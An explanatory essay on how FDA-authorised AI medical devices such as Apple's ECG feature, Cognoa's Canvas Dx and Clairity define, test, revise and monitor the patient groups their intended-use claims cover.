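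Apple reported a sensitivity of 98.3% and a specificity of 99.6% for its ECG app, which records the heart's electrical activity. These figures, given in Innolitics, cover only the recordings that the app could classify. Such figures are accurate but easy to misread unless the company also states what share of recordings the app could classify.

### Three ways to leave patients out

An intended-use claim can leave out a patient group because nobody tested the device on that group, because the device performed poorly on it, or because the company chose to claim only the group with the best results. The label may look the same in all three cases, but each case requires different evidence.

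| Reason for the boundary | Example | Proof needed for the patients who remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tested the group | People under 22 and Apple's rhythm feature | The original study, if its protocol already left the group out |
| The device did badly in the group | Portable X-ray machines in the invented example | A new test, or a correction covering every group the company might have removed |
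| The company claims only the group that did well | A claim for one hospital's patients after their results came out best | A new test, or a planned claim with an adjustment for all the groups compared |

Removing a group because it did badly biases the results for the remaining groups, though often only slightly. Leaving out an untested group does not, because no result influenced the decision. Suppose a device has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten groups, and the company tests 100 patients in each. Chance alone will give the worst group about 15 errors. If the company drops that group, the error rate in the other nine will appear to be about 9.5%. If it keeps only the best group, the apparent rate will be about 5.6%, little more than half the true rate.

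As with driving permits, a company should need less evidence to exclude a group than to promote the device for one.

Clairity tested patients with implants in its study, got an inconclusive result, and kept them inside the claim with a warning, which fits none of the three cases. Cognoa did something similar with some children it had not tested. Its study left out children with epilepsy, deafness, certain genetic conditions and several other problems. The indications do not exclude these children, but the label warns that their results may be unreliable.

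A warning preserves access for people who might benefit, and it accurately reflects the evidence. But it protects patients less than an exclusion does, because the doctor has to notice it and decide what to do. A warning is most suitable when, as with Clairity, a wrong score is unlikely to cause immediate harm and there is no particular reason to expect the device to fail. If the results suggest it does fail, the company should exclude the group.

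### How well companies test their claims overall

These three devices had sizeable clinical studies, but many others did not. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public documents for 903 devices on the FDA's list. It found reports of clinical performance studies for 505 devices (56%) and statements that there had been no such study for 218 (24%).

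Of the 505 devices with studies, 41 had prospective studies, which follow patients forward from the start, and 12 had randomised studies. Only 29% had results by sex and 23% by age group, so for most devices an outsider could not check whether the claim held for women or older people, let alone whether the company had considered narrowing it.

The count may miss evidence that a company left out of its public summary or gathered for an earlier version. For example, Cognoa reported no new clinical testing when it obtained a further clearance for its device in 2025, under the name Canvas Dx. Someone who read only the summary of that clearance could record the device as untested, although it was identical to the one in the study of 425 children.

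Outside researchers have sometimes found much worse performance than the developer reported. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a sepsis warning model from Epic, a large hospital records software company, on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but the study found 0.63. At the alert level studied, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Hospitals were using the model without FDA authorisation, so this was not a failure of the FDA's review. Different definitions of when sepsis begins may explain part of the gap.

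Comparing several products on the same patients avoids some of these disputes. Aaron Lee and colleagues (2021) ran seven programs for detecting diabetic eye disease, one of them FDA-authorised, on images from 23,724 US veterans. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. All seven had essentially the same purpose, so a hospital could learn very little about which program would work for its patients from the wording of a claim.

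Recalls provide some evidence of how AI devices perform after authorisation. Branden Lee and colleagues (2025) examined 950 devices and found that 60 of them accounted for 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and they mainly affected devices without reported clinical validation. Weak testing may have let faults through, but the pattern does not prove this, because companies with little clinical evidence may differ in other ways. A recall can also concern a software bug unrelated to the intended-use claim. A device that misses disease in one group may never be recalled because nobody has noticed.

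### Revising a claim with a change control plan

A predetermined change control plan describes future changes to a device and how the company will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. Such a plan can work like a preregistration for an operating envelope if it fixes the permitted changes, the test data and the pass marks before anyone builds the new version.

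Innolitics' *Canvas Dx* describes Cognoa's plan, which was cleared in April 2025. The plan lets Cognoa use data from ordinary use to retrain the model, add new inputs and move the thresholds between "positive", "negative" and no result. According to Innolitics, Apple's plan for its rhythm feature requires the company to finish training and tuning each new algorithm and lock it before release, then test that its accuracy holds up against the existing version. Neither company submitted new clinical data to get its plan cleared.

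Cognoa can make these changes only within its existing indications. It could not use the plan to start selling the software for ten-year-olds, and a major change in intended use would require a new application. But moving the thresholds changes which children get an answer, so the company can change an important boundary without rewording the indications.

If Cognoa moved the thresholds so that the software gave a result for half of the 425 children instead of a third, it would have to classify about 78 more children, who would be among the harder cases. If it classified 70% of them correctly, its overall accuracy among children with a result would fall from 88% to about 82%. Many families might prefer that because more of them would get an answer, but doctors would need to know about the change because a "positive" would no longer mean quite the same thing.

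The company would need to confirm the new thresholds in other children, and it should compare each version with the best earlier one so that small losses do not add up.

Cognoa's 2025 summary gives the baseline, the share of children who get an answer, as 31.76%, with a confidence interval of 63.58% to 87.67%. This must be a mistake, because the interval does not contain the estimate. The figures in the original study imply an interval of about 27% to 36%.

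#### Monitoring after authorisation

Data from ordinary use can show whether a claim still holds and fill gaps left by the original study. As a condition of authorisation, Clairity must monitor how its software performs in practice, look for the causes of any change and tell users about its current performance. The label must also combine results from the original study with those from monitoring. This gives the company a regular way to correct a claim that turns out to be too broad.

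The main difficulty is finding out whether the software's predictions were right. Clairity predicts cancer over five years, so the full results for mammograms taken in June 2025 will not exist until June 2030. In the meantime, the company can watch for sudden changes in the scores at each site, which might reveal a problem with a new machine. But stable scores do not show that the predictions are correct, and by 2030 the company may have replaced the software several times.

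Cognoa would get its answers sooner, but probably not for every child. A family that receives a clear "negative" may never see a specialist. If the company then measures accuracy only among children who did see one, it will miss many of the autistic children whom the software wrongly cleared. The FDA calls this verification bias. It would be a particular problem here because the original study found one wrong "negative", so even a few missed cases would change the estimate considerably. To avoid this bias, Cognoa could pay for specialist assessments of a random sample of children, including some with negative results.

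Monitoring could eventually settle the question about breast implants. About 2% of the exams in Clairity's study came from patients with implants, so a clinic network performing 100,000 screening exams a year might collect roughly 2,000 a year from such patients. It would have enough exams within two to five years, depending on the true AUC, but would then have to wait another five years for the last outcomes. Testing the software on past mammograms with known outcomes would be much quicker, provided they came from sites that had not contributed to its training.
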